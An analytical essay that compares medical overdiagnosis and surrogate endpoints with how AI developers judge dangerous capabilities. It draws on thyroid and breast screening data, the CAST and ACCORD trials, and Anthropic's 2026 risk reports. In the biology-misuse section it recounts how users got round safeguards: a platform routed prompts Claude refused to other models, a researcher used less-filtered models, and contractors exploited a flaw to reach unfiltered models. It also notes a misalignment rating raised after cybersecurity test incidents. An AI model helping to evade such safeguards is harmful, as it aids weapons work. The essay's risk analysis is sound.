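If screening finds a cancer in an 80-year-old woman ten years before it would cause symptoms, and she dies of a heart attack at 84, she was overdiagnosed. The same finding would not be overdiagnosis in a 50-year-old woman who lives to 85, because she would have lived long enough to develop symptoms. According to *Screening and overdiagnosis*, the word originally referred only to diseases that were harmless in themselves, whatever the patient's life expectancy. Under the newer definition, a dangerous cancer also counts if the patient dies of something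 else before it causes symptoms, so the earlier a test finds a disease, the more overdiagnosis it can cause.

Overdiagnosis is easy to confuse with false positives, misdiagnosis and overtreatment. A mammogram is a false positive if it shows a suspicious shadow but a biopsy finds no cancer. In a misdiagnosis, the doctor mistakes one disease for another. Overtreatment means giving more treatment than the patient's condition calls for, and it can follow a correct diagnosis of a serious disease. Overdiagnosis usually leads to overtreatment, but a doctor who finds a small, slow-growing prostate cancer may decide only to monitor it. Some overtreatment can also be justified, and Moynihan and colleagues give the example of early antibiotics for a patient who may have bacterial meningitis.

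### How researchers measure it

Doctors can almost never tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because once they have removed a cancer, nobody can find out what it would have done. Researchers can only estimate how many patients in a population were overdiagnosed.

The ideal way to measure overdiagnosis is a randomised trial in which one group is screened, the other never is, and researchers follow both until everyone has died. By then, every cancer that was going to cause symptoms has done so, and any extra cancers in the screened group are overdiagnosed. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* would also accept follow-up of more than two decades, but no breast screening trial has combined follow-up that long with a control group that was never screened.

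Researchers therefore mostly use population records. They project the number of cancers expected without screening from earlier trends, then calculate

excess = (observed cases − expected cases) ÷ expected cases.

*Estimation of overdiagnosis using short-term trends and lead time estimates*, a study of Norwegian breast screening, identifies two major problems with estimating overdiagnosis from the excess of diagnosed cancers over the expected number. The expected number is a guess at how many cancers would be diagnosed without screening, and some of the excess consists of cancers that would have appeared later anyway.

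Lead time alone can produce a large excess of diagnoses. Suppose that 100 people a year develop symptoms of a cancer, and that a new screening programme finds every case three years early. In its first year, the programme finds the 300 cases that were already detectable plus 100 new ones. After that, it finds 100 a year. Over five years, doctors diagnose 800 cases instead of the 500 expected without screening, an excess of 60%, although all of these cancers would eventually have caused symptoms.

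Comparing diagnoses with deaths can help detect overdiagnosis. Deaths should rise with diagnoses if more people are developing dangerous cancers, and fall if screening is finding dangerous cancers early enough to cure them. When diagnoses rise steeply and deaths stay flat, the most likely explanation is that most of the extra cancers were harmless, though better treatment could also hide a real increase in disease. Oke, O'Sullivan and colleagues based a method on this comparison, described in a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016). They used British death rates from 1950 to 1978 to predict cases and deaths for ten cancers between 1980 and 2012, and subtracted the predictions from the actual numbers.

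### Thyroid, breast and prostate cancer

South Korea is the clearest example. In 1999, the government began a national screening programme for several common cancers. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra for about $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate. Doctors found more than 40,000 cases in 2011, while deaths from the disease stayed at about 300 to 400 a year.

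Almost all of the patients had some or all of the thyroid removed, and most then needed hormone tablets for life. In insurance records for more than 15,000 of them, 11% had damage to the glands that control calcium and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Lead time cannot plausibly explain such a large rise in diagnoses, because the increase lasted for years and deaths did not fall. There were also many harmless cancers to find. In 1985, Finnish pathologists reported finding small cancers in about a third of the 101 people whose thyroids they examined at autopsy. After a group of Korean doctors spoke out against the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

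The evidence on breast cancer is much less clear, with estimates ranging from less than 5% to around 50%. Much of the disagreement is about lead time. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* examines programmes in northern and central Italy, where doctors diagnosed 36.2% more cancers than predicted after screening began. The excess fell to 4.6% when the researchers replaced the cancers that screening had found in each year with the number that would have caused symptoms in that year.

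In Sweden, the uncorrected excess among women aged 50 to 59 was 69%. *Complexities in the estimation of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* compares ways of correcting it. Moving some cases to an older age group reduces the excess to 54%, and a fuller adjustment reduces it to 39%. The paper does not present 39% as the true rate of overdiagnosis, and argues that other researchers had read too much into the Swedish figures. The number of cases fell after the first round of screening and then rose again over six years, which is hard to explain by overdiagnosis alone. But the data left out very early cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, and including them might have raised the excess.

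Corrections for lead time can also be too large. A harmless cancer looks much like a very slow one. Researchers who count harmless cancers as slow will overestimate the average lead time, and their correction will then remove some of the overdiagnosis they were trying to measure. The Norwegian study uses lead times estimated without overdiagnosed cases, which is meant to avoid this problem.

Some of the published percentages also use different denominators. If doctors find 120 cancers where they expected 100, the excess is 20% of the expected cases but only 17% of the cases found. *Public Opinions about Overdiagnosis* (Moynihan, Nickel and colleagues, 2015) cites a British inquiry's estimate that 19% of breast cancers found during screening may be overdiagnosed, and a US task force's estimate of 17% to 50% for prostate cancer screening. Researchers largely agree that overdiagnosis happens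 in breast, prostate and thyroid cancer, but only the thyroid figures are so extreme that the choice of method hardly matters.

### When a dangerous capability would do no harm

In AI, lead time corresponds to how long a model's capability would take to lead to the feared harm if the developer added no safeguards, and the patient's remaining life to how long the model stays available. If the developer retires the model before the harm would have occurred, the finding was correct but the model was overdiagnosed. Retirement can prevent the harm only while the developer controls the weights, because the developer cannot retire stolen or publicly downloaded copies.

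A capability might never lead to harm because nobody able to use it wants to. Terrorist attacks with biological weapons have been rare, but US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that several states probably maintain active offensive programmes for biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, named Russia, China and North Korea in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). A weapons programme means that some capable groups are interested, though it does not prove that a government would release a pathogen that could spread to its own people.

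In its August 2026 Risk Report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave rough probabilities for novel weapons. It put the chance that a given group would try to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then release the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. For ten such groups, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall range Mowshowitz reports.

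Even at 1 in 50, there is a 98% chance that a decade passes without such a catastrophe. On these figures, most models that cross the threshold for novel weapons would be overdiagnosed. The safeguards could still be justified, because the treatment threshold already allows for the low chance of harm. Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low, because states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. If he is right, the past record understates how many people would want to use a capable model.

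A capability may also be harmless because attackers lack something else they need. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 for leaving radiological and nuclear weapons out of its main analysis. Attackers who want those weapons mainly lack materials, and Anthropic judged that knowledge would speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more. Evaluators might therefore correctly identify expert knowledge of nuclear physics in a model that never helps anyone build a bomb.

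For biology, the obstacle might be laboratory skill, equipment or a sample of the pathogen. Such an obstacle could stop a novice permanently, but a trained virologist with a laboratory may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. Mowshowitz makes this point against Anthropic's view that a single conversation would rarely help much. Obstacles can also disappear during a model's lifetime, for example if a supplier starts selling a material that was previously hard to make.

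Cyberattacks require no laboratory, and many people want to carry them out. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes criminals, political activists and suspected state spies who used its models to attack many organisations between December 2025 and August 2026. One criminal group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. These attacks fell well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but they make it hard to argue that a strong cyber capability would go unused.

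Finally, attackers may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Thresholds that compare a model with old tools make this kind of overdiagnosis more likely, because a model can cross such a threshold without adding anything to what other companies already offer.

But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will add safeguards. Anthropic tries to deal with this by estimating both the risk its models add beyond that from other developers' models and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A model overdiagnosed by the first measure could still be dangerous by the second. The alternative models may also exist only because of the restricted one. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of training their models on millions of Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It found in its own research that a model trained this way can gain dangerous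 capabilities without the original's safeguards.

### Eleven months without filters

Autopsies showed how many people had lived with untreated thyroid cancer. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, whose filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the system that would have recorded suspicious conversations.

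Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers from a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

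This is useful evidence that few people try to misuse a model for biological weapons when they have the chance. It also gives a rough upper limit on the rate, because researchers who observe no cases among n people can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Here the limit is 6 in 100,000 if the review would have caught every malicious user, or 12 in 100,000 if it would have caught only half. Even the lower figure would allow up to 6,000 malicious users on a service with 100 million customers, assuming that its customers resembled the contractors.

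They may not. The contractors were doing a job, probably expected someone to read their work, and had no obvious way to know that the filters were off. A person who wants to build a weapon opens an account for that purpose. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so they may still have refused some of the contractors' requests.

The review was weakest for the red-teaming conversations, where an attacker was most likely to be. Many of the vendors that hired the contractors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with a vendor. Dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work in that job. If one of the 378 red-teaming conversations was malicious, a random sample of 30 had a 92% chance of missing it.

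We can learn almost nothing about rare catastrophes from the gap. Suppose the yearly chance of a pandemic caused with a model's help is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the two figures compared earlier for the treatment threshold. The chance of eleven months without one is about 99.9% in the first case and 99.999% in the second, so a quiet eleven months barely helps us choose between them. An attacker might also need years to turn a model's advice into a weapon. And since Anthropic was never sure Claude Opus 4 was above the threshold, the lack of harm could mean the original finding was a false positive rather than an overdiagnosis.

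Although it found no misuse, Anthropic corrected the rating it had published in February. It had described the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and it now says the risk at the time was low. The February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic thought the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. The correction is reasonable, because a safeguard can fail without anyone exploiting it. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from very low to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) makes clear that this was a separate change. Anthropic attributed it to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

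In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its biology filters. Anthropic found no sign that the contractors had used it for weapons, but the incident shows that some contractors would seek unauthorized access.

### Suspected misuse in biology

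In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military institute would carry it out. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform to send other companies' models the prompts that Claude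 would refuse. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and probably had access to samples of the virus. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these two models provided mostly clerical help. In the third case, a customer of an account reseller used the more capable Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, in about an hour. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that could be used in medicines or as weapons, and the filters let most of that work through by design.

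These cases weaken two of the reasons for expecting no harm. Some users already have laboratories, training and perhaps the pathogens, so the practical obstacles that stop a novice would not stop them. Several also have links to states that might want such weapons. The evidence that they intend harm is much weaker. The researchers hid their locations, but anyone in a blocked country, including a scientist working on a vaccine, has to do that to use Claude. More worryingly, one researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports, though a scientist might also do this to protect unpublished work.

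The September cases and the contractor review are hard to combine into a base rate. The review covered a known number of people, but few were likely to be weapons scientists. The September cases do involve specialists of that kind, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable. More broadly, in 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Together, the two sources suggest that misuse is very rare among ordinary users and more plausible among a small group of specialists, whom a count of ordinary users would mostly miss.

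### GPT-2 and the end of a restriction

Developers rarely remove a safeguard and watch what happens, but OpenAI did so in 2019. That February, it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. At first it released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent computer science graduates, had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

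When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, so holding back the full model was probably achieving little by the end.

Critics of AI safeguards often use GPT-2 as an example of needless caution. It was probably closer to a false positive than to overdiagnosis. OpenAI had no written threshold at the time, and GPT-2's text became incoherent too easily for it to do most of what the company feared. Later models could do it, so OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but several years early. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

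Lifting the restriction on GPT-2 was informative because spam and fake news are common. If the model had made them much easier to produce, researchers could have expected to see signs of this within months. Pandemics are too rare for researchers to learn in this way whether a model makes them more likely.

### Telling prevention from overdiagnosis

When a developer adds safeguards and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models during the period covered by its September report. It had given those models strong cyber safeguards, so the result is consistent with the safeguards working, but also with attackers being satisfied with the weaker models they were already using.

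Moynihan and colleagues describe a cycle in which doctors find more harmless disease, treat it, and see their patients do well. The good results strengthen their belief in the treatment, so they look for more of the disease. An AI developer could fall into the same cycle by counting every year without an incident as a success for its safeguards. Critics can make the opposite mistake of taking those years as proof that the danger was imaginary.

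The table compares what each explanation would lead an observer to expect.

| Observation | False positive | Overdiagnosis | Successful prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack while safeguards are in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large uplift in a controlled trial without safeguards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked users who have the intent and the means to go further | Possible, but the model could not have helped them enough | Few or none, unless they can get equal help elsewhere | Some |
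| More attacks where a similar model has no safeguards | No | No | Yes, given enough time |

A controlled trial can identify a false positive, but it cannot distinguish overdiagnosis from prevention, since the model has the capability in both cases. The most direct test would be to observe a similar model without safeguards. Models whose weights anyone can download come closest, because users can remove whatever protections the developer included. But to be 95% confident that a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is no higher than 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 years of observation without one, added up across all such models. If the danger is real, the experiment could also end in the disaster that the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

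Studying attempts would be faster. When a filter blocks someone who seems to have harmful intent and a working laboratory, investigators could try to find out what that person does next. If the project stalls for lack of the blocked information, that is evidence that the filter prevented harm. If the project fails later for a reason that no model could have fixed, the filter was probably unnecessary in that case. If the person gets the same help from another model, as the chikungunya researchers may have done, the filter only moved the problem, which would still matter to the industry.

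This depends on developers having records of what people tried to do. Anthropic now argues that it needs to keep some data and verify users' institutions in order to offer its strongest biology capabilities safely. The records were incomplete in both of its most informative cases, because the setting that disabled the contractors' filters also disabled logging of suspicious conversations, and the chikungunya platform sent its requests through a service that kept no data.

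## Surrogate endpoints in medicine: when a stand-in measure misleads

Catastrophes are too rare for AI developers to count, so they use test scores as proxies for the risk. Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcomes they care about are slow to appear or uncommon. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming describe those outcomes as direct measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint, such as a patient's cholesterol level, is a measure that researchers use in place of one of those outcomes.

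### Why trials use surrogates

The ACCORD diabetes trial shows how much time a surrogate can save. It tested whether stricter control of blood sugar would prevent heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. The researchers expected only 2.9% of patients on standard treatment to have one of these events each year. To have a good chance of detecting a 15% reduction, they enrolled 10,251 patients and planned to follow them for about 5.6 years, according to *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008). The difference in blood sugar between the two groups was clear within four months. A trial that measured only blood sugar could have been much smaller, shorter and cheaper.

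Surrogates have other advantages. Measuring the real outcome may require an invasive procedure. Over a long trial, patients may also start other treatments or die of unrelated causes, which makes an effect on survival harder to see.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Under it, a surrogate is valid for a particular set of treatments if testing whether their effects on the surrogate differ is also a valid test of whether their effects on the real outcome differ.

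He turned this definition into two criteria. Suppose that the outcome is death. Let λ(t) be the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive, S(t) the record of a patient's surrogate measurements up to then, and x the treatment. The criteria are

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)) and

λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t).

Under the first criterion, once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment they received does not improve our prediction of their risk. If cholesterol were a valid surrogate for death in a drug trial, patients with the same cholesterol record would die at the same rate whether they took the drug or a placebo. The second criterion requires the surrogate to help predict death. Prentice also had to exclude treatments that change the surrogate in ways that offset each other and leave the average risk the same.

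A correlation between the surrogate and death satisfies only the second criterion. The table shows why correlation is not enough, using invented figures for a drug that suppresses extra heartbeats. Each row represents 1,000 patients.

| | Patients with extra beats | Deaths among them | Patients without extra beats | Deaths among them | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 20 (4%) | 70 |
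| Drug that only suppresses extra beats | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 36 (4%) | 46 |
| Drug that also adds 5 points to everyone's risk | 100 | 15 (15%) | 900 | 81 (9%) | 96 |

In every row, patients with extra beats are more likely to die. Both drugs improve the surrogate by the same large amount, but one prevents 24 deaths and the other causes 26. Only the drug in the middle row meets Prentice's first criterion.

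The criteria are difficult to check. Researchers often use a version with four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to a multiple sclerosis drug. The treatment must improve the outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the surrogate must correlate with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A trial can meet the last condition just because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect. Researchers also have to measure the real outcome to check these conditions, which is what they hoped to avoid by using a surrogate.

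Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that the two criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for outcomes with two possible values, such as dead or alive. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measures would qualify. He also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. For example, blood pressure might work for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing two cholesterol drugs.

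### How a surrogate fails

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes the main ways that surrogates fail. One is that the surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. For example, pneumonia causes fever, but a drug that only lowers the patient's temperature does not cure the infection.

A surrogate can also capture just one of several paths to an outcome. Heart disease has many causes, so a drug that improves one of them may do little to reduce the total risk. Improving several may also help less than expected. Prentice cites the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treatment group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but not the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggests that such improvements may take a long time to show a benefit and may never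 fully undo earlier damage.

Finally, the treatment may have effects that the surrogate does not measure. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol, but a placebo-controlled trial found that it increased heart problems. A surrogate can also miss benefits. Prentice notes that smoking could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of educational programmes, but not in a trial of drugs to prevent the disease. A drug that prevented cancer without changing how much people smoked would look useless if the trial measured only smoking.

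### CAST, torcetrapib and ACCORD

Heart attack survivors who have extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. Researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, most of whom had few or no symptoms. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and researchers randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo in the main trial. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate measure, the suppression of extra beats.

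Two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased the risk of death. In the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs (7.7%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Non-fatal heart problems were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would also have missed the danger.

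Torcetrapib was a drug for raising HDL, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) summarises the main trial. All 15,067 patients could take atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also received torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. The researchers had planned to run the trial for 4.5 years but stopped after a median of 550 days. By then, 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had suffered a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the control group, and 1.2% had died, compared with 0.8%.

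LDL's failure as a surrogate is more surprising than HDL's, because statin trials had already shown that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks. Torcetrapib must have done some harm that outweighed any benefit from better cholesterol levels. Its effect on blood pressure was an obvious possible explanation, but patients whose pressure rose by more than 2.5 points died less often than the rest (0.9% against 1.5%). The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The investigators considered this a possible cause, but they could not rule out that the drug's intended mechanism was itself harmful.

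The ACCORD trial tested glycated haemoglobin, a surrogate that doctors already used to guide treatment and that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. In earlier observational studies, each additional percentage point was associated with a 12–14% higher risk of death. The researchers aimed for a level below 6.0% in the intensive group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the standard group, and achieved medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. If lowering blood sugar had the effect that the correlation implied, the intensive group should have had about 12–13% fewer deaths. Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or one extra death for every 95 patients treated for 3.5 years. The researchers ended the intensive treatment 17 months early.

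This result is less clear-cut than CAST's. The estimated increase in the death rate was 22%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%, and the intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports that after nearly nine years the groups no longer differed in overall deaths, but cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher in the intensive group.

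ACCORD compared two treatment strategies, and patients in the intensive group took more drugs of every class. The extra deaths could have come from the drugs, the speed at which blood sugar fell, or the low blood sugar. Dangerously low blood sugar was three times as common in the intensive group, but the researchers judged it had probably contributed to only one death in each group.

Blood sugar may still be a useful surrogate for other complications of diabetes. In an earlier British trial, intensive treatment reduced a combined measure of seven diabetes-related events but did not significantly change deaths. DeMets writes in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate may correlate with one clinical outcome but not with others.

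In all three trials, researchers could not explain the extra deaths they reported. Fleming and DeMets' categories help doctors understand how a surrogate could fail, but they are much less useful for predicting which treatment it will fail for.

### Surrogates that have worked

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is one of the most successful surrogates. The virus causes AIDS by destroying immune cells, so viral load is directly on the causal path. In the 1990s, trials of drug combinations showed that suppressing the virus also prevented AIDS and death. Regulators now approve HIV drugs based on viral load, but still need separate evidence about side effects.

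Blood pressure is also a good surrogate for the risk of stroke. Several chemically different kinds of drug lower it, and trials have found that they prevent strokes too. Drugs that work in different ways are unlikely to share some other effect that prevents strokes, so the lower blood pressure is probably the reason. A new blood-pressure drug could still have a hidden harm, so a good reading does not prove that it is safe.

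### Checking a surrogate across trials

In a single trial, patients with better surrogate results may live longer because they were healthier to begin with. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* therefore distinguishes patient-level surrogacy, where patients whose tumours shrink live longer, from trial-level surrogacy, where treatments that shrink more tumours also extend life by more. Only trial-level surrogacy justifies replacing survival with tumour shrinkage when testing a new drug.

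To check for one, researchers collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, γᵢ, and on the outcome, θᵢ. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a model in which

θᵢ ~ N(α + βγᵢ, τ²).

The effects on the outcome are therefore scattered around a straight line with variance τ². For a useful surrogate, β is not zero and α is zero, so a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has, on average, no effect on the outcome. For a perfect surrogate, τ² is also zero, so the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly.

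Researchers often summarise the relationship with a correlation, r, or its square, R², which is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for r is at least 0.85. Another summary is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a real benefit.

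*Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (October 2026) applies both measures to 18 randomised trials of surgery or radiotherapy aimed at a small number of secondary tumours. It tests progression-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse, as a surrogate for overall survival. The correlation was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91), so it falls short of IQWiG's standard for high reliability. The threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.79, meaning that a treatment had to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 21% before the model predicted longer survival. In trials that allowed up to five secondary tumours, the required cut was 42%. Subgroup estimates like this one are fragile because each subgroup contained between three and nine trials.

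Researchers also have to test a surrogate endpoint separately for each disease. Earlier analyses had found that progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) correlated well with overall survival, but nobody had specifically tested it in breast cancer, so Filis, Filis and colleagues (2026) did so in *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)*.

Regulators have often accepted surrogates without this kind of evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of the approvals, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%. In a separate comparison of 185 trials across medicine, treatment effects were 28% to 48% larger in trials that used surrogates than in trials that measured outcomes of direct importance to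 patients.

*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, published in 2026, cites a review in which only 14% of cancer drug approvals based on surrogates later showed an improvement in survival. Some of the other drugs may still have helped patients. They may have improved quality of life, and a trial can miss a survival benefit if patients in the control group later receive the new drug. The paper also argues that surrogates save relatively little time.

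### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that the FDA considers "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit", in the words of *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. The company must then run confirmatory trials. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trials show a benefit, and otherwise the company or the FDA can withdraw it.

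The case for accelerated approval is that patients with a fatal disease may die before the final trial results are in. It gave people with chronic myeloid leukaemia earlier access to imatinib, which greatly improved their outlook. Olaparib shows the risk. The FDA approved it for a type of ovarian cancer in 2014 because it shrank tumours in a 137-patient trial with no control group. In a later trial that compared it with chemotherapy, it had a negative effect on survival, according to *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*. Its maker then withdrew it for that use.

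*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and estimated the effect of early access for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. About 179,000 Medicare patients received these drugs early and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. But three of the 90 uses accounted for 68% of the gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

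Conversion to regular approval was a poor guide to which drugs extended life. About 80% of the patients took drugs for uses that the FDA later converted, but only 45% took drugs that improved survival. One reason is that the confirmatory trials often relied on surrogates too, which could leave the original uncertainty unresolved. Naci and colleagues cite research that found such reliance in more than half of accelerated approvals.

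Many confirmatory trials were also late. Nearly half of the drug uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry, and patients may be reluctant to join a trial that might give them something else. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished sooner if they had started the confirmatory trial before approval. This doesn't prove that starting early caused the faster completion, but it is a plausible way to keep a provisional approval from becoming permanent.

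### When a surrogate earns trust

The medical evidence suggests five conditions that could also apply to stand-in measures in other fields:

- The measure is on the main causal path to the outcome, and deliberately changing it has been enough to change the outcome.
- Across several independent studies, larger effects on the measure go with larger effects on the outcome.
- Those studies cover the same kind of intervention, population and outcome as the new decision.
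- Researchers look separately for harms and benefits that the measure would miss.
- Decision-makers state in advance how large a change they need to see, then check the real outcome by a fixed date and reverse the decision if the benefit does not appear.

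## How well capability tests track real harm

Doctors can trust a surrogate measure when changes in it reliably predict changes in the outcome that matters to patients. Nobody can check this directly for the most serious AI risks, because no AI-assisted catastrophe has happened. But researchers measure models at several points between training and real-world harm, so they can check whether results at one point predict results at a later one.

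| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many calculations the developer used to train the model | What the model learned from them |
| Knowledge test | Whether the model can answer expert questions | Whether it can carry out a task |
| Agent task | Whether the model can finish a piece of work with software tools | Whether people could use its help |
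| Uplift trial on a computer | How much better people answer questions or write plans with the model | Whether they could carry out the plans |
| Laboratory trial | How much better people do hands-on work with the model | Whether anyone would attempt an attack, and get the materials for it |
| Observed incidents | What people have actually done with models | Harms that are rare or have not happened yet |

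A rise in one measure is a warning of harm only if the later measures tend to rise with it.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have mostly used the first measure. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model.

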